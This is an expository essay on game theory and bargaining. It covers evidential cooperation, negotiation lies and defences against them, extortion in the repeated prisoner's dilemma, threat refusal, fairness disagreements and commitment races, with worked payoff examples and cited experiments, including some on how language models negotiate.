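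A team can protect its members somewhat by pursuing a goal other than the highest total payoff. Chater (2014) describes virtual bargaining as a type of team reasoning in which the team does what its members would have agreed to. In the earlier choice between (10, 0) and (4, 4), a team that maximises the total picks (10, 0). The player who gets 0 would not agree to that, because the baseline of (3, 3) is better for them, so the virtual bargain is (4, 4).

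Neither theory gives an own-payoff maximiser a reason to cooperate in the dilemma. Mutual cooperation is the obvious bargain, but each player does better by breaking it. Gold and Colman argue that it can be rational for a player to do their part if they already identify with the group. They see large and probably insurmountable problems with proving that identifying with the group is itself rational, and think morality is a more promising basis for that identification.

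### One's own choice as evidence

Hofstadter (1985) argued for cooperating in a way that doesn't require concern for the group. He wrote to 20 friends and colleagues, asking each to choose whether to cooperate or defect without consulting the others. Each choice counted against all 19 other players, with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

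Hofstadter reasoned that rational people in identical positions would reach the same answer, just as children who correctly divide 507 by 13 all get 39. Either everyone would cooperate or everyone would defect, and each player preferred that everyone cooperate. He called this reasoning *superrationality*. But fourteen of his twenty friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each.

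*Evidential decision theory* extends the idea to players who are only fairly similar. It recommends the act with the highest expected payoff given that you perform it, so it takes into account what an act indicates as well as what it causes. Suppose there is one other player, who chooses the same as you with probability *c*, whichever act you choose. If you cooperate, you expect 3*c*. If you defect, you expect

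5(1 − *c*) + *c* = 5 − 4*c*.

Cooperating is better when 3*c* is greater than 5 − 4*c*, or when *c* is above 5/7 (about 71 per cent). When *c* is 1/2, your choice is no evidence about the other player's, and defecting is worth 3 while cooperating is worth 1.5.

*Causal decision theory*, which evaluates an act only by what it causes, recommends defecting whatever *c* is. The other player's answer might as well already be in a sealed envelope on your desk. Your choice can't change it, and defecting gets you more whatever it is.

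Hofstadter replied that this assumes the logic that leads you to defect now is unconnected to the logic that led the other player to an answer earlier. If you divide 507 by 13 and get 49, then find your mistake and write 39, you should change your beliefs about the answers in other people's envelopes, even though those answers stay the same. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* considers exact copies who decide in the same circumstances. If their decisions are deterministic, one copy can't defect while another cooperates, so no copy could get the payoff of 5 that makes defecting look attractive.

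A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still defect. On this view, finding yourself about to defect is evidence that the envelope holds a worse answer for you, but defecting still gets you the most from whichever answer it holds. Even when the two sides agree on every probability and payoff, they disagree about whether you should hold the other player's answer fixed when you compare your own acts.

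Medical examples seem to favour the causal side. In one that Oesterheld discusses, a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them likely to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum gives some protection, lowering the death rate from 99 to 89 per cent among people with the gene and from 11 to 8 per cent among people without it. But most people who chew have the gene, so chewing looks like a bad sign. An evidential reasoner would apparently refuse the gum and lose the protection.

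Oesterheld replies that the gene presumably works by making people want gum. Someone who decides by studying the figures is acting for a different reason, so the decision is weak evidence about their genes. This reply would fail if the gene influenced how people reason about the figures. The reply doesn't weaken the case for cooperating, because similar players share the reasoning itself. Oesterheld adds that some decision theories recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with a copy, because they take into account similarity between decision procedures but ignore a common cause such as a gene.

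Causal decision theory recommends a kind of cooperation in one special case. If someone is going to copy you tonight and have you play against the copies tomorrow, committing today to cooperate will cause all of them to cooperate. A commitment you make after the copying won't affect what they do.

Even an evidential reasoner will rarely have a reason to cooperate with a stranger. Suppose you think you are a typical member of some population, and that every proportion of cooperators in it, from none to all, is equally likely. Cooperating would raise your estimate of that proportion to 2/3, and defecting would lower it to 1/3. *c* is therefore 2/3, which is slightly too low to justify cooperating. If you also knew the results of Hofstadter's experiment and thought his friends were typical of the population, you would estimate the proportion of cooperators at about 35 per cent if you cooperated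 and 30 per cent if you defected. The expected payoff would then be about 2.2 for defecting and only 1.0 for cooperating.

Knowing what others will do can therefore hurt everyone. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reliably tells each player what the others will choose. A player's own choice is then almost no evidence about the others' choices, so each player defects, even if told that everyone else will cooperate. Players who foresee this have a reason to commit in advance to ignoring the prediction.

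Similarity can also spread doubt. Hofstadter describes a game in which 20 people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who hold back get nothing. Holding back is worth only about $88 on average if each of the other 19 has an independent 12 per cent chance of pushing. A player who notices a slight hesitation in herself can take it as evidence that the others are hesitating too, which makes her more inclined to push, and so on. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and suspects that clever people are more prone to it.

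### Cooperating with agents one will never meet

Oesterheld applies evidential reasoning to agents so far apart that nothing one does can affect the other. He thinks the universe is probably large enough to contain many such agents, and that some of them reason as we do but want different things. Some may also care about what happens in places they can't reach.

Suppose one agent wants only to reduce suffering, and little suffering is left where it lives. It can either reduce suffering there slightly further, which is worth 1 by its own values, or create a society with rich art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value them. A distant agent who loves art has the opposite opportunity, because it has neglected suffering that it could easily relieve. Neither will ever learn what the other did. But if they reason alike, each agent's decision to help is evidence that the other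 helps too.

Causal reasoning does not support this proposal, since neither agent can reward, punish or even observe the other. Cooperation could also be indirect, with one agent helping a second, who helps a third, who helps the first.

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) treats how much each agent should help as a bargaining problem. In the model, each agent's utility is the sum of what all the agents separately contribute to it. Treutlein proves that when the trade-offs each agent faces are smooth, the outcome is Pareto optimal only if all the agents maximise the same weighted sum of utilities.

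To see why, suppose that agents A and B each have 100 units of resources, and that spending *r* units on either agent's values adds √*r* to that agent's utility:

| What the agents maximise | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own utility | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Each counts its own utility double | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Both count the two utilities equally | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Both count A's utility double | 17.9 | 8.9 |

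If each agent counts its own utility double, each spends 80 units on its own values and 20 on the other's. Moving one more unit to the other's values would lower an agent's own utility by about 0.06 and raise the other's by about 0.11, so both would gain if both moved a unit. Oesterheld adds that an agent that favours its own values has evidence that similar agents elsewhere are favouring theirs.

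When trade-offs are less smooth, agents can use somewhat different weights and still lose nothing, as the candidate and the recruiter could in the job example.

### Choosing the weights

The last row of the table is also Pareto optimal, but B would do better by ignoring A. The agents therefore need to use the same weights, and those weights must leave neither agent worse off than if it ignored the other. Utilities have no natural common scale that would help them choose these weights.

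One solution is the rescaling mentioned earlier, which sets each agent's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. Oesterheld objects that this could leave a millionaire worse off for compromising with a beggar. Suppose A still has 100 units but B has only 1, so on their own they get 10 and 1. Rescaling gives their utilities equal weight, so both split their resources evenly. Each then gets about 7.8, and A has no reason to take part. Another proposal, which adjusts the scales until both utilities vary by the same amount, gives the same result here.

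Treutlein recommends choosing the outcome first and deriving the weights from it. In this case, Nash's rule gives A about 10.6 and B about 3.0, more than each would get by acting alone. A's utility then has about three and a half times the weight of B's.

But the agents can't discuss which rule to use. Treutlein suggests that Nash's rule might stand out to reasoners everywhere because it is simple and follows from plausible axioms, but describes this as a judgement of psychological plausibility. Evidential reasoning alone leaves far too many possibilities, as the folk theorem does for repeated games. Treutlein extends a result by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn to show that, with suitable beliefs, evidential reasoners can sustain any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as the one where each pursues only its own values.

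Each agent also has to guess whom the compromise includes. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents would get 3 each on their own. Under Nash's rule, two of them would get 4.33 each and the third 5.67, although the third can do little for the others. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other.

### Unseen values and weak correlations

The café's program could learn what the bakery wanted from its offers, and the bakery could refuse a bad deal. Distant agents can't make offers or refuse deals, so a well-meant act based on a rough model of their values can easily harm them. Oesterheld thinks biological and cultural evolution provide at least weak evidence about what distant agents value, and recommends acts that many different value systems would favour. Such acts are less likely to do harm, but they give up some of the gains from serving one set of values well.

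The gains can also shrink quickly if agents think their own values are more common than others'. Treutlein's model has two kinds of agent with different values. The table gives each agent's gain from cooperating, as a percentage of what it would otherwise expect. Utility is either the square root or the logarithm of the resources spent. In the logarithmic case, each agent has a billion units of resources.

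| Chance that a distant agent has the other values | Gain with square roots | Gain with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

The square-root gains fall so fast because an agent that thinks the other kind is rare both expects less help and gives less. With logarithms, a small amount of help is worth much more, so the gains fall more slowly. (The logarithmic percentages also depend on where the scale starts, which here is at one unit of resources.)

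Finally, an agent's choice has to be evidence about what distant agents do. Oesterheld argues that a very weak correlation can be enough because there may be so many of them. If your decision to help is evidence that each of a billion agents is 1 percentage point more likely to help, you can expect ten million more of them to do so. In his version of Hofstadter's game, cooperating gives every other player $2 and defecting gives you $5, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff if it leads you to expect more than 2.5 additional cooperators. With 19 other players, each would have to be about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate, while with a billion, a tiny increase would be enough.

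However, the agents whose choices match yours include some who share your values and make the same sacrifice, so having more agents increases the total sacrifice as well as the gain. Whether cooperation is worthwhile depends crucially on how strongly your choice is correlated with those of agents who have different values, compared with those who share yours. In the example of suffering and art, each sacrifice of 1 produces 100 for the other side. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if your decision to help goes with more than one additional helper who has the other values for every 100 who share yours. If each sacrifice produced only 1.2, you would need more than five for every six.

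If the only agents who reason like you are near-copies who share your values, you have nobody to trade with. Oesterheld doubts that they are the only ones, because agents with almost any values can use the same method of making decisions. That seems right, but agents with different values may still differ in how seriously they take this argument for cooperating, and none of them can ever find out what the others did.

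## How is an agent that seeks mutual gains exploited, and what protects it?

Agents that deal with each other directly can make offers, refuse them and see what the other does, but they can also lie and make threats. Lies are a particular problem for a mutual-gain seeker because it bases its proposals on what it thinks the other party wants, and much of its evidence comes from that party. Unlike an honest estimation error, which can hurt either side, a lie introduces an error chosen to benefit the liar.

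### Misreporting how much one wants something

Suppose Maya and Tom have to divide a hectare of land and get nothing if they fail to agree. If Maya's share is *x*, her utility is √*x* and Tom's is 1 − *x*. The square root means Maya dislikes risk. She would be as happy with a guaranteed quarter of the land as with a coin toss for all of it, while Tom would need a guaranteed half.

If both report their utilities honestly, Nash's rule gives Maya the share *x* that maximises √*x*(1 − *x*), which is 1/3. If she instead reports that her utility equals her share, the rule maximises *x*(1 − *x*) and gives her 1/2. Her true utility rises from 0.58 to 0.71, and Tom's falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

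Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that reporting a utility equal to one's share is best whatever the other party reports, as long as nobody can claim to enjoy risk. If both do this, they divide the land equally. Every division is on the Pareto frontier, so the lie causes no inefficiency. It isn't clear that Maya has wronged Tom, since honesty would have given her less only because she dislikes gambling.

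The equal division depends on limiting what Maya and Tom can report. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, removes that limit and finds many possible outcomes. Nash's rule guarantees each party at least half of the highest utility it reports, so Tom can claim that he needs three quarters of the land to reach half of his highest utility. In Gómez's model, if the reports are incompatible, a coin toss decides who gets all the land. Maya likes that no better than a guaranteed quarter, so she may as well accept a quarter. But if she commits to a report first, she can hold out for half. With these utilities, any share for Maya between a quarter and a half can be an equilibrium, and whoever commits first has the advantage.

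When there are several goods, people can also lie about which they prefer. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) found that such lies need not destroy the gains from trade. When the parties can misreport their preferences under Nash's rule, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and some others, one equilibrium is the division they would reach by buying the goods at market prices with equal amounts of money.

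For example, suppose Maya and Tom divide a kilogram of apples and a kilogram of oranges. Maya values the apples at 2 and the oranges at 1, and Tom values them the other way round. With equal money, she would buy the apples and he would buy the oranges. They can also reach this result if both falsely claim to like the fruits equally. Nash's rule then gives each of them a kilogram of fruit. Any mixture is equally good according to their reports, so a tie-breaking rule can give Maya the apples. She can't gain by changing her report, because the rule guarantees Tom half of his reported maximum, which is a kilogram of fruit. That leaves her at most one kilogram, and she already has a kilogram of the fruit she prefers.

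In Sobel's game, the parties' strategies include the rules for breaking ties. If the rule cut both piles in half, each party would get 1.5 instead of 2. Sobel's result therefore shows that liars can end up with an efficient deal, but not that they always will.

### Charging for a concession that costs nothing

Suppose again that the candidate and the recruiter both want her to work in San Francisco, which is worth 1,200 points to each. The recruiter discovers this first. He pretends to prefer New York and offers to give way if she accepts $1,600 less in salary. She agrees, which loses her 1,200 points on the exercise's salary scale and gains him 1,200, so she has given up her whole gain from San Francisco to get a location he wanted anyway.

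O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, found that people used this trick in 28 per cent of simulated laboratory negotiations. Some lied about their preferences, while others kept quiet when the other side offered what they wanted. The trick was more common among negotiators who cared mainly about their own results, and less common when both sides realised that they wanted the same thing. It led to favourable outcomes for those who used it.

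*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) describes a more general version. A liar who knows the other party's priorities claims to share them. Their interests then seem opposed on every issue, so the other party thinks an equal split is the best fair deal available.

In the job example, the recruiter values vacation at 4,000 points and the bonus at 1,600. Suppose the candidate claims to have the same values, although hers are the reverse. She proposes a 10 per cent bonus with 11 days of vacation, so she appears to give up a lot on the issue that matters more to her. By her false numbers, each side gets 2,800 points. In fact, she gets 4,480 and he gets 2,800. The lie gets her the same contract she proposed earlier, when only she could make an offer, and the recruiter thinks they have divided the gains equally.

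Gratch and colleagues tested the lie on 75 people online, who imagined dividing a basket of fruit with a partner. Everyone received the same offer, but the partner's statements varied. When the partner falsely claimed to share the participant's preferences, 88 per cent accepted. Only 58 per cent accepted when the partner honestly described different preferences, and 56 per cent when the partner revealed nothing. People also rated the liar's offer as fairer, and trusted the liar about as much as the honest partner. As in the earlier experiments on information, an unequal offer was less acceptable when people could see that it was unequal. (The negotiation was imaginary, and real stakes might change the figures.)

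One defence is to offer the reverse deal. The recruiter could propose a 2 per cent bonus with 19 days of vacation, which is also worth 2,800 to him. It is worth 2,800 to the candidate by her stated priorities, but only 1,120 by her true ones, so she has to accept a much worse contract or contradict herself. If the recruiter claims to want New York, the candidate can test him in a similar way by offering a choice between San Francisco at the current salary and New York for $1,600 more. She is indifferent between the two, while his true interests favour San Francisco.

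The candidate could copy the recruiter's priorities only because the recruiter revealed them first. If both write down their priorities before seeing the other's, anyone who wants to lie has to guess which lie will help.

### Generosity without conditions

An agent that always puts weight on the other's payoff is vulnerable even if nobody lies. Suppose two people can divide €10 if they agree, and get €2 each if they don't. The proposer cares only about money and makes the only offer. The responder has a fixed attitude *A* towards the proposer, so it accepts a share *x* if

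*x* + *A*(10 − *x*) ≥ 2 + 2*A*.

A proposer who knows this offers the smallest share that meets the condition:

| Responder's attitude | Smallest share it accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | €2.00 |
| 0.1 | €1.33 |
| 0.2 | €0.50 |
| 0.25 | €0 |

A responder with an attitude of 0.25 accepts an offer of €0, although it could get €2 by refusing, because its refusal would cost the proposer €8. Damer and Gini's agent, which stays 0.1 friendlier than its opponent, would accept as little as €1.33 from a selfish proposer. A mutual-gain seeker that insists on at least its own baseline accepts no less than €2, but the proposer still takes all the gain.

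Language models sometimes concede without securing enough in return. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave models information about their partners' preferences. The models interpreted it early and accurately, and often responded to what their partners valued, but they did not consistently secure gains on their own priorities in exchange, so the information did not reliably improve their results. When the researchers required models to specify a return for each concession, individual offers looked more strategic but the final agreements were no more efficient.

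It is harder to tell whether selfless instructions make models easier to exploit. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) assigned greedy, fair or selfless beliefs to models in games where one proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. Greedy proposers reached agreement with selfless responders 95 per cent of the time and with greedy responders 93.7 per cent of the time, so the responder's selflessness made little difference to how often they agreed.

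An opponent who discovers that an agent concedes has a reason to push harder. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* raises this possibility for people who learn that they are negotiating with accommodating language models. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier research in which people easily exploited models through persistence and adversarial prompts. An agent can protect itself by conceding only in return for something, and by not treating a repeated demand as new evidence about what the other party needs.

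### Extortion in repeated games

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can take an unfair share while still giving the other a reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a class of strategies that do this very precisely. They let a player fix her own average surplus over mutual defection at a chosen multiple of the other player's surplus, whatever the other player does. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a multiple of 3, the rule is

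extorter's average − 1 = 3 × (victim's average − 1).

The extorter needs to remember only the previous round:

| Previous round | Extorter's surplus minus 3 × victim's | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

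Each probability is the extorter's last move, counted as 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected, plus the number in the middle column divided by 26. After mutual cooperation, for example, this gives 1 − 4/26 = 11/13. Over a long game, the extorter switches from cooperation to defection about as often as she switches back, so the added amounts average zero. The numbers in the middle column must then average zero too, however the victim changes the frequency of each row, and this is the rule the extorter wants to enforce.

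The victim's best reply is to cooperate every time. The extorter then defects in 4 out of every 11 rounds and averages 3.73, while the victim averages 1.91. If the victim always defects, both end up with 1. A multiple of 5 raises the extorter's best result only to 3.94 and lowers the victim's to 1.59. As the multiple rises further, the victim's gain from cooperating shrinks towards zero. With a multiple of 1, the two players' surpluses are equal, and Tit for Tat is one of the strategies that enforce this.

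Two extorters do badly together because each insists on a surplus three times as large as the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. Once both have defected, neither will cooperate again. Extorters therefore do worse as they become more common. They could avoid this by recognising each other and cooperating, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that the advantage would not last because opposing strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition.

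People often resist extortion even when yielding would earn them more. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what kind of opponent they faced. The extortionate programs outscored the students they played, but the students cooperated with them only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for generous programs. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones.

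Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether students knew they were playing a computer. When students knew and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 per round and the generous one 2.26. Extortion did not beat generosity when the game had only 60 rounds or when students didn't know. This suggests that people resist extortion partly because they hope to teach or punish someone, and eventually yield when they know their opponent is a computer.

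Extortion by people also depends on the setting:

- Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, found extortion in human pairs when a player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10 per cent more than their partner. Partners fought back by defecting, but the extorters did not become more cooperative. Without the bonus, extortion would not have paid, and in pairs who had no chance of a bonus, generous play prevailed.
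- D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a game in which only one of the two roles allowed extortion. When new partners could see how often a player had cooperated in all earlier rounds, 10 of 29 players in that role earned more than mutual cooperation would have given them. None of 27 did so when partners could see only the player's last move.
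- In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power than their partners, in a setting that allowed partner replacement. The powerful players who extorted averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't. Their partners averaged 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

The second result is that reputation is a limited defence. A public record exposes someone who always defects, but it also lets a player show that they cooperate just often enough to be worth dealing with.

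### Threats and the policy of refusing

An agent that knows what another agent values also knows what to threaten. Suppose a café gains €400 from Saturday's bread, after paying for it, but only €60 from Tuesday's. The bakery makes a €50 profit on Saturday's bread. A bakery that knew less might threaten to skip Tuesday's delivery, but one that knows the café's preferences well will threaten to skip Saturday's, and can demand an extra €300 for delivering as usual.

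If the café considers each threat separately, it pays, because €300 is less than €400. The bakery then has a reason to make the same threat next week. But if the café refuses all such demands and the bakery knows this, a bakery that cares only about its own payoff won't make the threat, because carrying it out would cost €50 and gain it nothing.

The policy of refusing threats fails when a bakery doesn't know about it, doesn't believe it, or has committed itself to carrying out its threats. Let *f* be the fraction of weeks in which this happens. Refusing costs the café an average of €400*f* a week, and always giving in costs €300 a week, so refusing is cheaper if *f* is below 3/4. The policy is hardest to keep in a week when the bakery really will carry out its threat, because refusing then costs the café €100 more than paying. But making an exception gives other suppliers a reason to hope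 that the café will give in to them too.

The café must also distinguish a threat from a hard bargain. If another customer has offered the bakery €300 more for Saturday's bread, the bakery would sell to them for its own benefit. A café that refuses to match the offer on principle loses €100 and deters nobody. A useful test is whether the other party would still do the harmful thing if it had no hope of influencing anyone. (Another idea is to give an agent a *surrogate goal*, something harmless for threats to target instead of what it really values.)

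The same choice arises with an extorter in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, identify fixed strategies that they call "unbending", against which an extorter earns the most by demanding an equal split. One example is a generous strategy of the kind that Hilbe and colleagues tested, which keeps its own shortfall below 3 at three times the other player's. Combining its rule with the extorter's gives these averages:

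| Extorter's multiple | Extorter's average | Unbending player's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.43 | 1.29 |

Against an extorter using a multiple of 3, a player who yields completely gets 1.91 a round. An unbending player gets about 0.41 less, but lowers the extorter's payoff by 1.23. If the extorter responds by demanding an equal split, the unbending player gets 3 a round from then on and makes up the loss from ten rounds of resistance within four rounds. Hilbe and colleagues found a similar trade-off among their students. Cooperating 10 per cent less with the strongly extortionate program cost a student about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents.

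Refusal gains nothing if the extorter never adapts. Press and Dyson imagine an extorter who sets her strategy and never revisits it, so the victim can only hurt himself by resisting. The unbending strategy in the table also averages 0.69 against a player who always defects, less than the 1 it could get by defecting too. Refusal therefore makes most sense when the other party can see the policy and is likely to respond to incentives.

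### What each defence gives up

| Defence | What it protects against | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Repeated taking without giving | Payoffs during retaliation, and cooperation after a mistake |
| Verification | False claims about facts | Time, money and deals too small to justify a check |
| Contingent terms | False claims about what will happen | Certainty, and deals that nobody can enforce |
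| Limited disclosure | Targeted threats and offers at one's bare minimum | Trades that neither side discovers |
| Firm reservation value | Persistence and excessive generosity | Deals that would have been worth accepting |

Reciprocity is the only one of these that can work without a court or any private information, but it requires the parties to deal with each other again. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had language models negotiate contracts and then decide whether to comply. When the other side defected, the models defected in return in 89.5 to 100 per cent of the relevant games, which made them fairly hard to exploit. But they also often defected on counterparties that cooperated, so an agent can retaliate reliably and still be a poor partner.

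Verification is worthwhile only if it costs less than the expected loss from a lie. If a feigned concession would lose the candidate 1,200 points and she expects one 28 per cent of the time, as in O'Connor and Carnevale's experiment, a check that always exposes the lie is worth up to 336 points to her. Checking facts doesn't catch negotiators who mislead others with true statements, a tactic Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues study in *Artful Paltering*. For example, the recruiter might truthfully say that most new employees start in New York and let the candidate infer that he wants her there.

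Contingent terms make people pay for their false predictions. If the recruiter promises that the candidate will earn €10,000 in commissions, she can ask him to make up any shortfall. This doesn't work for lies about tastes, because nothing that happens later will show how much he wanted her in San Francisco. Contingent terms can also transfer risk to someone who, like Maya, dislikes it. Somebody also has to enforce the terms. In the contracting experiment, the models complied no more often when their contracts covered more contingencies.

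When an agent discloses only some information, it matters which information it withholds. If the candidate hides everything, she and the recruiter may miss the chance to logroll. But she can reveal that she cares more about the bonus without revealing the least she would accept. This still carries some risk, because the recruiter could pretend to share her priorities and use the same lie on her. Exchanging information in small steps helps somewhat. In Gratch and colleagues' simulations, lying did best once the liar knew the other party's full ranking of the issues, but honesty sometimes did better when the two parties had exchanged only part of their rankings.

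A firm reservation value guarantees that an agent won't accept less than it could get elsewhere. To protect any of the gain above that, it has to demand more, and then it loses some deals. Suppose the candidate has another offer worth 2,000 points, and the most that the recruiter can give her is equally likely to be anywhere from 2,000 to 4,000. He always offers her the least she will accept. If she insists on *r* points, her average gain is

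(*r* − 2,000)(4,000 − *r*)/2,000.

Her average gain is highest, at 500 points, when *r* is 3,000, but she then loses half of the deals that could have benefited both.

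## What if both sides want a mutual gain but disagree about how to divide it?

A candidate who holds out for more points can lose a deal because she doesn't know how much the recruiter can give. But two negotiators can lose a deal even when each knows exactly what the other values, both want an agreement and neither is lying.

Suppose the candidate and the recruiter each refuse on principle to accept less than they think is fair. She thinks Nash's rule is fair and insists on 3,500 points. He prefers Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and insists on 4,507. If she gets 3,500, the most he can get is 4,200, so no contract satisfies both. Both do worse than they would have under either rule, because she gets nothing and he hires the other applicant, who is worth 2,800 points to him.

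### Incompatible demands

A *demand game* reduces the problem to its essentials. Ana and Ben can divide €10. Each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to €10 or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Suppose they consider only two demands:

| | Ben demands €6 | Ben demands €4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana demands €6** | 0, 0 | 6, 4 |
| **Ana demands €4** | 4, 6 | 4, 4 |

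A mutual-gain seeker who looks for something better than (0, 0) finds both (6, 4) and (4, 6), and still has to choose one. Demanding €6 is better for Ana if Ben is more than two thirds likely to demand €4. If each is that confident that the other will demand €4, both demand €6 and get nothing. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each demands €6 a third of the time. Both then demand €6 in one game out of nine, and each averages €4.

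If Ana can announce an irreversible demand for €6, Ben's best response is to ask for €4, so each has a reason to commit first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries about agents that choose acts entirely by their expected consequences and ignore, for example, whether the other party's past misbehaviour created their current options. Such an agent gives in to whoever commits first, which rewards others for committing before they have thought carefully.

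The danger is that both sides will commit before either sees what the other has done. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda in which two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both systems can commit before either learns of the other's commitment.

An escape clause may not solve this. If each system demands 60 per cent unless the other has already made an incompatible commitment, the other does best by making that commitment, so each may prefer to leave the clause out. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from 2025, argued that an agent can resist this pressure by committing before it simulates the other. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and then suggested only that the proposal could stop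 a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster.

### Accepting an unfair deal without rewarding it

In 2013 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a principle for agents with different ideas of fairness. Under it, an agent should accept a deal it thinks unfair only if the other side also gets less than it would from the deal the agent thinks fair.

Suppose Ana thinks €5 each is fair, while Ben thinks he should get €6 because he did more of the work. If Ana accepts €4, she gives Ben and everyone else a reason to claim that they deserve more. If each insists on their own idea of fairness, both get nothing. Under Yudkowsky's principle, Ana can accept a deal that gives her €3.90 and Ben €4.90 and wastes the other €1.20. Ben gets less than the €5 she thinks is fair, so he hasn't gained by disagreeing. Ben can accept the deal too, because Ana gets less than the €4 he thinks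 is fair for her.

Under this principle, they can at best come very close to €4 for Ana and €5 for Ben. Their honest disagreement over €1 therefore costs them slightly more than €1 between them, and a disagreement over €3 would cost slightly more than €3. Ben wouldn't gain by pretending to think he deserved €8, because he would still get less than €5, while Ana would get less than €2. Ana can give him a positive reason to be honest by making his share fall a little further below €5 as his claim rises.

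Ana and Ben would both rather share the €1.20 than waste it. But if Ben expected to get part of it, he could gain by exaggerating his claim. The loss also discourages an unfair claim only if the person making it actually bears it. Yudkowsky points out that a seller can't discourage an unfairly low price by selling only half as much if the buyer can get the rest next door on the same terms.

### Refusing at random

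When an agent can't conveniently waste part of a deal, it can refuse unfair offers some of the time. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes Yudkowsky's version for a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose Ben proposes how to split €10 with Ana, and €5 each is fair. If he offers her €4, he would keep €6, so she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. If he offers €3, he would keep €7, so she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/7. Either way, he expects less than the €5 he would get by offering half.

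*ultimatum game*, an online article, gives a formula for this. Ana accepts an offer *q* below €5 with probability

(5/(10 − *q*))^1.01.

The exponent is slightly above 1 so that Ben's expected payoff falls gently as his offer gets worse:

| Ben's offer | Chance that Ana accepts | Ben's expected payoff | Ana's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 100% | €5.00 | €5.00 |
| €4 | 83% | €4.99 | €3.33 |
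| €3 | 71% | €4.98 | €2.14 |
| €2 | 62% | €4.98 | €1.24 |
| €1 | 55% | €4.97 | €0.55 |

If Ana refused every offer below €5, she would get nothing from someone who honestly thought €4.99 was fair. If she accepted every offer, anyone who could predict this would offer her very little.

Random refusal costs more than wasting part of a deal. If Ben offers €4 because he honestly thinks it is fair, he and Ana together lose €1.68 on average, compared with just over €1 under the earlier arrangement. The difference comes out of Ana's share, because she gets nothing when she refuses. Like the café that refuses threats, she has to keep to her policy even when accepting would pay her more.

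People often refuse low offers more frequently than this rule requires. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares American students with Kenyan farmers, almost half of whom rejected offers of 30 per cent. If half of responders refuse such an offer, the proposer can expect to keep only about 35 per cent of the total on average. A refusal rate of 29 per cent would already make the offer worth less to the proposer than an equal split that is always accepted. The two groups also differed in how willing they were to punish unfairness at their own expense, so a proposer who judges strangers by the standards of their own group can lose a deal even when acting in good faith.

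### Making failure less costly

These methods require each side to decide what is fair. Another approach lets the parties bargain as they would have anyway, but reduces the harm when they fail to agree.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each parliament leaves the decision to a delegate whose judgement it trusts more than its own. A delegate can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

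| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
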